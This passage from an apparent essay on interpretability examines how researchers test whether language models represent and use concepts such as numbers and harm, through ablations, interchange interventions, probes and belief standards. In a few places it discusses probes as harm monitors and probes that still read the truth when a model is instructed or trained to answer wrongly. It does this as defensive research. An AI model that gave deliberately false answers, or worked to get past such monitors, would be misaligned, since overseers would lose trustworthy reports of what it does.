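Backup pathways can hide the fact that a model uses a state. Harding warns that if a researcher edits an early layer, other mechanisms in the network may cancel the effect. Suppose two states both register the overdose and the model predicts a bleed if either is active. Removing one doesn't change the prediction, although the model uses both. A language model can also draw on earlier text, so erasing "overdose" at one position may achieve little if a later layer can recover it from the original order. The difficulty is the same as in the case of Batman's heart attack, where removing one cause of death leaves another to take its place, and the remedy is similar. If a backup starts working only after the edit, the researcher can hold it at the value it had in the original run. If both states were active all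 along, the researcher has to remove both. Finding all the backups may be hard, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model does not use what was removed.

Edits can also produce false positives. An edit may push an activation outside the range the network computes on real inputs, and Harding notes that the resulting odd behaviour can grow with each later layer. If a state normally varies between 0 and 4, setting it to 40 may change the output for reasons unrelated to its usual role. This is a concern for steering experiments, including those that added a harmfulness direction to chat models.

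Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies of frogs that snap at cardboard cutouts as they would at worms. The behaviour suggests which features the frogs use to detect prey, unless the cutouts trigger a different mechanism than worms do. Interchange interventions reduce this problem because the copied values come from a real run. But copying only part of an activation can still create a combination that no real input produces, such as "overdose" in a patient's chart when the other entries rule it out.

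Harding suggests making the smallest edit that works and comparing it with random edits of the same size. Researchers can also translate each later layer's activation into a prediction and follow the effect of an edit layer by layer. This should show where a backup mechanism takes over or where the computation becomes abnormal. Harding does not test these proposals.

The most serious problem for causal abstraction is that a flexible enough search will find almost any algorithm. Researchers seldom know in advance which part of an activation to copy, so they train a mapping to find it. In distributed alignment search, the method *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes, the mapping is trained to select a few directions in the activation that, when copied, produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. More permissive definitions allow more complicated mappings. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that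 with no limit on the mapping, success tells us very little.

The warfarin example shows why. Suppose the network is a lookup table with four rows, each with an arbitrary activation of its own:

| Activation | Chart | Output |
|---|---|---|
| P | Usual dose, no antidote | Discharge |
| Q | Overdose, no antidote | Bleed |
| R | Usual dose, antidote | Discharge |
| S | Overdose, antidote | Discharge |

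No part of these activations needs to represent the dose. But a researcher with an unrestricted mapping can label each activation with the chart that produced it. To copy "overdose" from Q into R, the researcher changes R's label to "overdose, antidote", finds the activation with that label, which is S, and inserts it. The network outputs "discharge", as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap works too, so interchange accuracy is 100%, even though the distinction between the dose and the antidote comes from the mapping, not the table.

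One reply is to restrict the mapping, usually to a linear one, and test it on kinds of input not used to fit it. A table's labels would not help with a chart that wasn't in the table. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, for the same reason they give probes control tasks. If the search also succeeds there, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

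But the right restriction depends on how the network uses its activations, which is part of what the experiment should find out. Baker and colleagues point out that for brains, a linear decoder may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too lax, because real neurons have too few connections to add up everything a decoder can. Harding also leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers.

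A successful intervention therefore supports the claim that a model uses a representation only to the extent that the edit was realistic, the mapping was simple and the test covered new cases. The interventions that added a single vector at each layer of Othello-GPT do well by these criteria.

### Harm information that the model does not use

Networks can contain information that is easy to decode but irrelevant to their task. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects, whose intermediate layers contained linearly decodable information about each object's pose. A base model might contain information about harm in the same way. For example, a probe might combine the model's signals for a patient's age, dose and clotting time into a good estimate of harm that the model itself never computes.

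Whether that counts as representing harm depends on why we are asking. A monitor like the probes in Gemini can work even if the model doesn't use the information, and so can further training that turns the model into a harm classifier. Baker and colleagues note that adapting a network to a new task requires the right information in a usable format, whatever the original network did with it. They give a partial parallel from brain–computer interfaces, where an engineer might want to control a robotic arm with neural activity that reflects an intended movement but doesn't drive any muscle. However, experiments on macaques suggest that the patterns an interface can use are largely ones the brain already produces, and these presumably already have effects.

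Other purposes do require the model to use its information about harm. If its predictions never depended on that information, removing it will not make them less dangerous, and the information cannot explain why the model expected a bleed. Asking the model whether a dose will harm someone is also unsafe in this case, because the answer may come from what people usually write about the drug and not from the better estimate in the activations. Use is necessary but not sufficient for saying that the model believes the dose will harm someone.

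Knowing how a system uses a state is not enough to establish what the state represents, either. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small moving dark spots and controls the frog's attempts to catch prey. But according to Baker and colleagues, biologists still disagree about what its activity represents. Similarly, a state in a text predictor that raises the probability of words such as "negligence" and "compensation" might represent harm, but it might equally represent death or blame.

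An interchange intervention on the two inquest stories, which differ in whether the patient would have lived on the usual dose, could help separate these. A researcher would copy a state from the story in which she would have lived into the other one. If this made the model more likely to continue with a finding that the overdose shortened her life by years, but no more likely to describe the pharmacist as careless, the state would be functioning as a harm variable. If nothing changed, the researcher would still have to rule out a backup, because later layers could get the same information from the coroner's finding, which remains in the text. The model might also use the state only in other kinds of writing, such as a doctor's apology to the family, so one failed test would not show that the information was unused.

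## Numbers in models trained to predict

Tests of what a model uses are easier to run and interpret for numbers than for harm. If a researcher replaces a model's state for three with its state for seven while the model is adding five, the answer should change from eight to twelve. It is less clear what the model should do after a researcher edits its state for harm.

### What makes a state stand for seven

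Numbers also differ from harm in that they don't cause anything. A wound causes bleeding, the bleeding leads to a blood test and a chart entry, and the entry affects a model's activations. No such chain of causes connects the number seven to a model. When seven coins tip a scale, the cause is their weight. A written "7" can affect a network, but the number did not produce the numeral the way an overdose produces a high INR.

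If a state could represent only what causes it, neither a network nor a person could represent the number seven. That is hard to accept, so causal contact can't be a requirement for every concept. Contact with groups of seven things is not enough to explain how a state represents seven, because a group of seven coins is also a group of more than six coins and a group of metal objects, and contact with it does not determine which of these the state represents.

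The remaining way to tie a state to a number is through the state's role, meaning its causes and effects. A state for seven should arise when a model has counted seven items or read "7". It should lead the model to stop after seven responses, to rank seven above six, and to answer "12" when adding five. These causes and effects lie in the model, its input and its output, so researchers can test for them without needing a causal link to the number itself.

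The role has to include more than addition. If a set of states adds correctly, each state could also represent twice its number, because 14 + 10 = 24 is as correct as 7 + 5 = 12. Including counting in the role rules out the doubled reading, since the state for 7 arises after seven items, not fourteen.

### A count that nobody labelled

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested whether prediction alone can produce a state with such a role. They trained small networks on sequences with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, a trigger token, as many response tokens as demonstration tokens, and an end token. No token stood for a number. The training data left out sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 demonstration tokens, but the networks in the main analysis got more than 99% of test sequences right when the test included those lengths.

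A simple program can do this task with a single count that goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response. The researchers looked for this count in recurrent networks, which pass one vector from each token to the next. They used interchange interventions, which replace the part of the vector thought to hold the count with the same part from another sequence. If a network has processed seven demonstration tokens and receives the count from a sequence with three, it should give three responses after the trigger.

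With three kinds of demonstration token, the swap worked in 94.6% of trials for one type of recurrent network, the GRU, and in 99.3% for another, the LSTM. The team also tested a rival program that counts up demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts match. Swapping either count worked in only 42% to 54% of trials.

The networks spread the count over many units. In one small LSTM, the activity of two units closely followed the count, but copying the activity of both worked in only 39.9% of trials. Anyone relying on correlations might have mistaken those two units for the counter.

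The result also depended on the mapping used to find the count. In a version of the task with the same token for demonstrations and responses, swaps in the GRU worked in 37% of trials when the mapping could only rotate the vector. With a more flexible linear mapping, the swaps worked in 99% of trials, but swaps for the rival program worked in 97% to 98%, so the test could no longer show which program the network resembled. Swaps for a third program worked in 89%, so the flexible mapping did not fit every program equally well.

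Transformers with two layers solved the task without keeping a running count. Attempts to swap such a count worked in only 11% to 13% of trials. Even replacing the whole activation vector at the latest position after the first layer left the network's output unchanged in 96.4% of trials. The network seems to have recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step, adding one for each demonstration and subtracting one for each response. Swapping the value of a single token worked in 80% of trials, and in 93.5% when filler tokens prevented the network from relying on position.

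Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs another layer for each update to a running state, so two layers could not have kept a count up to 20. Large language models have many more layers, but they may also recompute things instead of storing them. If they do, a search for a stored harm variable could find nothing even though the model works out harm from the patient's chart whenever a prediction depends on it.

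### Adding on a circle

Language models trained on ordinary text can read numerals and do sums, and some appear to add by rotation. If the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 432 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 72 degrees, the position of 2. This gives the last digit of 12 but not the tens digit.

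A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It can then combine two positions with a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 7 and 5, this is (−0.309) × (−1) − (−0.951) × 0 = 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. The position of 8, 288 degrees, has the same cosine, so the network also needs the sine, which a similar identity gives.

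Circles with other periods supply more information about the sum:

| Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 5 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° + 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 18° | 43.2° | It is 12, or 112, or 212 |

The circle of period 100 could identify any sum below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees would turn 12 into 11 or 13. On the circle of period 10, the last digit stays correct unless the error exceeds 18 degrees. If the first circle places the sum between 10 and 14 and the second shows that it ends in 2, the sum must be 12. The circles of period 2 and 5 together also determine the last digit. Distinguishing 12 from 112 requires something that doesn't repeat, such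 as a value that grows steadily with the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found all of these components in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had correctly answered 77% to 98% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers fitted this formula to the activation for a number a:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

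C is a matrix of fitted weights. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J used this formula, the researchers gave it a sum such as 30 + 5, replaced the activation for 30 with the formula's value for 7, and measured how much the model's score for "12", the sum of 7 and 5, rose. At the best layer the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation for 7 and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the formula does not simply fit numbers in whatever order they are given.

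At the position where GPT-J predicts the answer, the activations fitted a helix for the sum. Layers 14 to 18 seemed to build this helix from the helices for the two numbers being added, and later layers turned it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so they inferred the rotation from what comes before and after it. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations, so the models may represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

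### One algorithm or many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each make certain answers slightly more likely.

For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, the team took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and matched 91% of them to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158.

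Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The effect on other problems was smaller. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy further, as expected if the rules work together. The 91% figure is weaker evidence, because the researchers drew up the types of rule after inspecting the neurons and counted an overlap of 60% or more as a match.

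The two studies differ more on how the models add than on how they represent numbers. A neuron that responds to even numbers could get its input from the circle of period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the inputs to important neurons rise and fall with the same four periods as the helix. The network may therefore use the rules to read and manipulate the helix, although Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism. It remains open whether the result should be called one algorithm, but the interventions in both studies show that information about numbers affects the answers.

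A predictor might handle harm similarly, with one rule for overdoses, another for falls and another for lawsuits. These rules could draw on a shared harm variable or work without one.

### Similar patterns without the same knowledge

A pattern that appears in many models doesn't necessarily show that they all learned the same thing, because it may come from the training text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

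The team then trained several types of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They used linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer but performed at chance on an LSTM, even though the LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10.

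This can happen because the pattern depends only on averages. It is strong if the average vector for numbers ending in 2 is far from the average for numbers ending in 3. A linear probe also needs the groups not to overlap, because it classifies individual numbers. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped. Yet in the experiments by Grant and colleagues, where the next token depended directly on a count, LSTMs had a variable that tracked the count very well.

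Fu and colleagues tested how the transformer learned about numbers by changing its training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random at the original frequencies, the periodic pattern survived but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29. The model therefore learned which numbers end alike largely because such numbers occur in similar contexts, which supports the compression argument.

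However, the model had learned only some properties of numbers. Probes for the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance. Separate networks trained only on addition learned different properties depending on the notation. Probes worked well for division by 2, 5 and 10 when the sums were in base 10, and for division by 3, 5 and 15 when they were in base 15. What a predictor learns about numbers therefore depends partly on how people write them.

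Probes on embeddings can't show that a network uses periodic structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports an intervention on small models trained on modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on a circle like the one in the example. When the researchers kept only the main periodic components of the activations at one position, average accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

### Number units in untrained networks

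Probes and similar analyses can also find numbers in networks that have learned nothing. The evidence comes from vision networks that were not predictive models. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported that a network trained only to recognise objects had units that respond most strongly to a particular number of items in an image.

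In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) then reported such units without training. They shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to remove what it had learned, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports similar units in another untrained network, including some that prefer an empty image. These units responded more variably than units did after training, and most preferred numbers at the extremes of the range.

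One explanation, described in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, is that a unit responds most to a particular number of dots because it adds inputs that rise with the number to inputs that fall. Suppose that for one to five dots, one input is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and another is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. Their sum is 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, so the unit responds most to three dots. Random connections will produce some combinations like this.

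The units may also be partly an artefact of the analysis. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Nasr and colleagues tested 37,632 units with only seven images for each combination of number and image type. With 20 images, the share of units that passed as number-selective fell to about 2%, and with enough images it fell to zero. The same analysis also found number units in a random network when it used few images.

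This criticism applies to the search for individual number units. A probe that combines many units might still estimate the number of dots, since more dots usually produce more edges for random filters to respond to. But nothing in an untrained network uses that estimate to count, compare or add, so the network meets the information standard at most.

A harm probe also needs an untrained language model as a control. Such a model still represents different words with different vectors, and its random layers preserve some of those differences. A probe on it could therefore separate many harmful texts from harmless ones by detecting words such as "poisoned".

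### What carries over to harm

Numbers have three advantages as a test case. The first is that people agree on how to define them. Everyone accepts that 7 + 5 is 12, but whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on which outcome is chosen as the default for comparison.

Researchers can also generate as many sums as they like, and a computer can label them without error. For harm, someone has to write pairs of cases such as the two inquest stories and judge what would have happened otherwise.

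Interventions on numbers also have exact predicted results. Inserting a count of three into a network should make it give exactly three responses. A state for harm, if inserted, should make some verdicts and diagnoses more likely, but the hypothesis rarely includes the size of the increase.

Even with these advantages, researchers can misidentify how a model works. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model with 599,296 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the carried digits almost perfectly, but some mechanisms that looked convincing on the examples used to find them failed on new examples.

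The argument about causal contact also applies partly to harm. The warfarin patient's bleed caused entries in her chart, but her survival on the usual dose never happened, so it caused nothing. If a state in the model represents her as worse off than she would have been, it must do so because of its role. For example, it might respond to evidence about how the drug works even when the outcome stays the same. The role of harm is less definite than the role of seven, which arithmetic specifies completely.

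Training a model to predict can produce a variable that nobody labelled, so it could also produce one for harm. This is most likely for kinds of harm that strongly affect the text that follows, since the count in the recurrent networks determined exactly when to stop. The same methods can be used to study harm, especially testing rival hypotheses, using new cases and comparing with untrained networks. Models probably don't represent harm with circles as they do numbers, because the circles reflect the repeating pattern of written numbers, and harm has no obvious equivalent.

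Researchers could study harm with some of the advantages they have when studying numbers by generating artificial patient charts from a structural causal model. They would know each patient's outcome under every treatment, so once they chose a default for comparison, they could label harm exactly and predict the result of each swap. If the charts also described how the treatments worked, a small network trained to continue them might form a harm variable that passed these tests. That would show that training on prediction can produce a harm variable, though a model trained on human writing might have learned something different.

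## From a harm concept to the proposition that something is harmful

A harm variable that passed every swap test would still be only a concept. It could be active when a model reads that a dose harmed a patient, that it did not harm her, or that it would have harmed her if a nurse had not noticed the mistake. Chalmers makes this point with the concepts KILL and HUMANS. If both are active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we would not know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or merely supposes it.

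### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a long-term goal for interpretability research, which he calls thought logging. A second system would take in the facts about a model's computation, and about its surroundings if necessary, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. For a model of hospital records, an invented log might contain:

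- Judgement (credence 0.9): the patient will take the tenfold dose.
- Judgement (credence 0.3): the patient will bleed within a week.
- Judgement (credence 0.25): the patient will bleed within a week, and would not have bled on her usual dose.

The third entry is the one that matters for harm, and it is the hardest to verify.

A complete log of attitudes is impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a neural network would encode in its activations. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive, and a network would encode them in its weights. If the records model believes anything, its belief that large doses of warfarin are dangerous is dispositional, and its judgement that this patient is in danger is occurrent. Chalmers also uses "attitude" broadly enough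 to cover a thermostat, which registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. This avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, but it also means that attributing an attitude to a model in the log implies less than attributing one to a person.

No current method comes close to producing such a log. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, on cases where they already know the truth, so they find only what they thought to look for. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without independent information about the system's goals.

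Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, because nobody has to list the concepts in advance. They are networks that re-express each activation using a few active units out of a very large number. The largest one Chalmers discusses was used to analyse the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet and had 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. The method mostly finds concepts rather than propositions, because there can't be a unit for every proposition. The units' labels can also be misleading. One unit was active when the model flattered people, but Chalmers points out that one can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, a unit that is active whenever a model writes cruel remarks need not be a concept of harm.

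A third method, causal tracing, starts from a fact the model can complete, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers corrupt the activations for "Eiffel Tower", then restore them one layer at a time to find which layer the answer comes from. They can then edit that layer to make the model place the tower in Rome, and even advise people to fly there to see it. Yet the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when it continues a sentence about a tower in Rome. An edit that changes only some of a proposition's consequences has probably not changed a belief in the ordinary sense.

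These methods correspond to theories of what gives a mental state its content. In information-based theories, content depends on what the state correlates with, sometimes only during evolution or learning. In use-based theories, it depends on how the state affects later processing and behaviour. Chalmers thinks that information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use-based theories work better for abstract concepts but often leave their content partly undetermined. Theories therefore increasingly combine the two. Harm seems to need both, because a test can detect a bleed, but "worse off than she would have been" is an abstract comparison.

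### Which patient was harmed

Suppose a ward report says that Ames received ten times her usual dose and Bell received her usual dose. Swapping the names would keep the same concepts but change which patient is in danger. To predict what happens to each patient, a model has to bind "tenfold dose" to one name and "usual dose" to the other.

Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggested that language models do this with something like tags. In simplified form, the activation for each item is the sum of a content vector c and a tag b:

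- Ames: c(Ames) + b₁
- tenfold dose: c(tenfold dose) + b₁
- Bell: c(Bell) + b₂
- usual dose: c(usual dose) + b₂

The network can identify who received the tenfold dose by comparing tags. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), multiplying the tags for "tenfold dose" and "Ames" number by number and adding the results gives 1, while the same calculation for "tenfold dose" and "Bell" gives 0. Swapping only the two names' tags should make the model treat Bell as the patient in danger.

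*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used this structure to read out whole propositions. The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, so the results do not come from a purely predictive model. Each text gave two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food each, which makes six propositions. Separate linear probes found the names, countries, occupations and foods. The method then assigned each country, occupation and food to the person whose tag was most similar to its own.

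To locate the tags, the researchers removed the difference between the two people's tags and calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute would together restore the correct pairing. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap pairings, even in texts with three people. Random sets of dimensions of any size did not swap them. The tags therefore meet the causal-role standard for this task.

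The researchers compared the probes with asking the model about each person. They scored each method by how often it got all six propositions right and by its Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions on both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either list. Assigning every attribute to the same person would get three of the six right and three wrong, for an index of 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored about 0.33 when the researchers replaced the tag dimensions with random ones.

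| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: Jaccard | Asking: all six right | Asking: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

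In the last two rows, the probes still recovered much of what the text said when the model's answers were wrong. But the model's biases also affected the probes. When a text contradicted a gender stereotype, for instance by making the chief executive a woman, both the answers and the pairings became less accurate, though the pairings less so. A model might similarly bind "careless" to the nurse in a text that blames the doctor.

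Harm is harder, partly because these texts stated every proposition outright, whereas a chart seldom states that a dose harmed someone. A full description of a harm also includes an act, who performed it and who suffered it, and in texts with three people the similarity scores did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third. Negation is also a problem because "the dose harmed Ames" and "the dose did not harm Ames" pair the same items. A hospital chart usually concerns one patient, but if she takes both warfarin and an antibiotic, a records model would still have to bind the harm to the right drug.

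### A workspace of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) proposes another way to list the concepts active in a model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method and tests it. For each word in the vocabulary, the method calculates the direction in the activations that, on average, most directly makes the model more likely to output that word. The workspace is the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe. It accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in activations, yet swapping one concept for another within it decisively changes what the model does. The name "global workspace" refers to a theory of the human mind in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once.

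Researchers can use the method to look for harm without labeling any cases, because the word "harm" already has a direction. But the method only works if the model's vocabulary has a word for the concept. In a model of hospital records, it would give a direction for each diagnosis and drug order but none for harm, since no token stands for harm.

The method also produces an unstructured set of words, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace binds concepts into roles. Dawlah and colleagues point out that such a set looks the same whether a model means to deceive its user or the user means to deceive the model. They tested three models, two of which they describe as base models, on 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences varied in who acted on whom, which person was mentioned first and the grammatical construction.

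Linear probes on the full activations at the end of a sentence identified a person's role with 98% to 99% accuracy. Probes on the workspace alone reached only 57% to 59%, slightly worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. This suggests that the models represent who did what mostly outside the workspace.

However, the high scores came from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When the researchers trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy on the full activations fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the way they set up the probes. Whatever the cause, the result is poor evidence for a general direction meaning "the person this was done to", which would be useful in searching for victims of harm.

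The researchers removed the ten most active workspace directions at the position of the person's name. In the larger Gemma model, the only chat model of the three, this lowered accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, though the model still answered 92% of control questions correctly. Removing random directions did little. The smaller Gemma model's accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, but the edit also damaged its answers to the control questions. The edit barely affected the Qwen model. So the chat model seems to depend on something in the workspace to work out roles, even though linear probes can't read the roles there.

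The team also tried to change the roles by steering, but this affected binding no more than control edits did. This is weaker evidence, because a check on whether the edits were strong enough failed on all three models. The probe results alone are a reason for caution about a monitor that looks for harm, because a list containing "nurse", "patient" and "harm" does not identify the victim.

### Acting as if it had observed the harm

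Another approach defines belief by what a system does, regardless of its internal structure. Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023 as part of an account of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates their definition, under which an agent believes φ if it acts as though it observes that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it believes φ.

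A purely predictive model acts only by assigning probabilities, so a researcher can apply the definition by adding entries to its input. Let φ be "the patient took the tenfold dose". Her chart contains the order but no record that she took it. Here are some invented predictions:

| Chart | Probability of a bleeding diagnosis within a week |
|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.18 |
| With an added note that she took the tenfold dose | 0.20 |
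| With an added note that the pharmacist stopped the order | 0.02 |

The first prediction is much closer to the second than to the third, so the model acts nearly as though it had observed φ. If its probabilities are consistent, and these notes cover the only two possibilities, then the first number is a weighted average of the others:

0.18 = w × 0.20 + (1 − w) × 0.02, which gives w = 0.89

One can read w as the model's credence that she took the dose. Read strictly, the definition requires the agent to act as though it were certain, so 0.89 is not quite belief.

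It is less clear how to apply the test to "the dose harmed her", because a note can record a bleed but nobody can observe how she would have fared on her usual dose. The closest observation is an expert's finding, such as an inquest verdict. But adding a verdict to the chart would also make complaints, reviews and legal letters more likely, and the model might respond to those rather than to the harm. A researcher could limit this problem by comparing predictions that the verdict should affect only through the harm, if there are any. There would be none for the patient whose week of pain leaves no trace in her record, so the test could not reveal a belief about her pain.

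The definition also gives the same result for a real order and for the teacher's altered copy of the chart, because the model makes the same predictions for both. So although the definition is easy to test, it can't distinguish believing something from supposing it.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Researchers can measure a person's credences by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change its activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or gives them a degree of confidence, and propose four conditions for calling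 it belief-like:

| Condition | What it requires | Example for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct verdicts on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | It marks "A tenfold dose of warfarin can cause a fatal bleed" as true |
| Coherence | Verdicts that fit together across negations, combinations and paraphrases | The credences for "the dose harmed her" and "the dose did not harm her" add up to 1 |
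| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works in every subject | The direction that works for overdoses also works for falls and fraud |
| Use | The state guides what the model outputs | Changing the verdict changes what the model predicts about her |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Harding's conditions for a concept also include information and use, but coherence applies only to something that can be true or false, such as "the dose harmed her", whose negation must be false if the sentence is true. The concept HARM has no such negation.

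A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate on a collection of simple facts that contained no negated sentences. When they added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they retrained the probes on other negated sentences. Many properties also coincide with truth on settled questions, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

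Coherence alone does not solve this. One method searches, without labels, for a direction that assigns opposite values to a sentence and its negation. But a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe can be almost as coherent as one that tracks truth, and the method proved fragile when sentences were reworded. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, adapts the method to harmful and safe statements and measures whether a model's representations stay consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed. This is a useful test of coherence, but a state that tracked what most people consider harmful could also pass it.

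Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable verdicts instead of accurate ones. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help to explain why a model performs well. For a model trained only on the writings of physicians who believed in bloodletting, the verdict that bloodletting helps might be reasonable, but a test of accuracy would count it against the model. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially selected text. They also exclude unsettled claims from the test, such as the claim that most people benefit from multivitamins. Many questions about harm are also unsettled, so a state would have to prove accurate on easy cases before anyone could use it on difficult ones.

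The conditions are hard to apply to the hospital-records model. Researchers usually test accuracy and coherence by giving a model sentences, but this model's vocabulary cannot express "the dose harmed her". They would have to compare whole charts instead, such as one in which the dose probably caused the bleed and one in which it probably did not. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in passing that researchers might study a model's own representation of possibilities without using sentences, and a records model would require that.

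### What is true and what the writer believes

A text predictor has to continue texts by people who disagree. The proposition that bloodletting is harming a patient could affect its predictions in every text about that patient, including the notes of a physician who believes in the treatment. Or the proposition could affect predictions only when the writer accepts it, in which case the model is tracking the writer's opinion.

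Both could be useful for prediction, and a model may well have separate states for them. An intervention could tell them apart. Suppose a researcher finds a candidate state and switches it on while the model continues the notes of a physician who recommends bloodletting:

| What the model predicts | If the state means "bloodletting is harming him" | If it means "the writer thinks bloodletting is harming him" |
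|---|---|---|
| The patient's strength the next day | Weaker | Little change |
| The physician's opinion of the treatment | Still mostly favourable | Unfavourable |
| Another bloodletting | About as likely, or more | Less likely |

The first row is the most informative, because the patient's strength doesn't depend directly on what the physician thinks. A probe tested only on modern textbooks could not distinguish the two states, since textbook writers usually believe what they write and are usually right.

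In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the probes still recovered what the text said when an instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers wrong. The state they read is therefore neither a record of the model's upcoming answer nor dependent on whether that answer is honest. But the people were invented and the text was the only source of information about them, so the experiments could not separate what the text asserted from what was true. That would require a text with an unreliable narrator. For example, a doctor might write that an overdose did no harm, while the blood results he copies into his letter show that the patient is bleeding. If the probes returned "unharmed", they would be reading the doctor's claim; if they returned "harmed", they would be reading something closer to what had happened to the patient.

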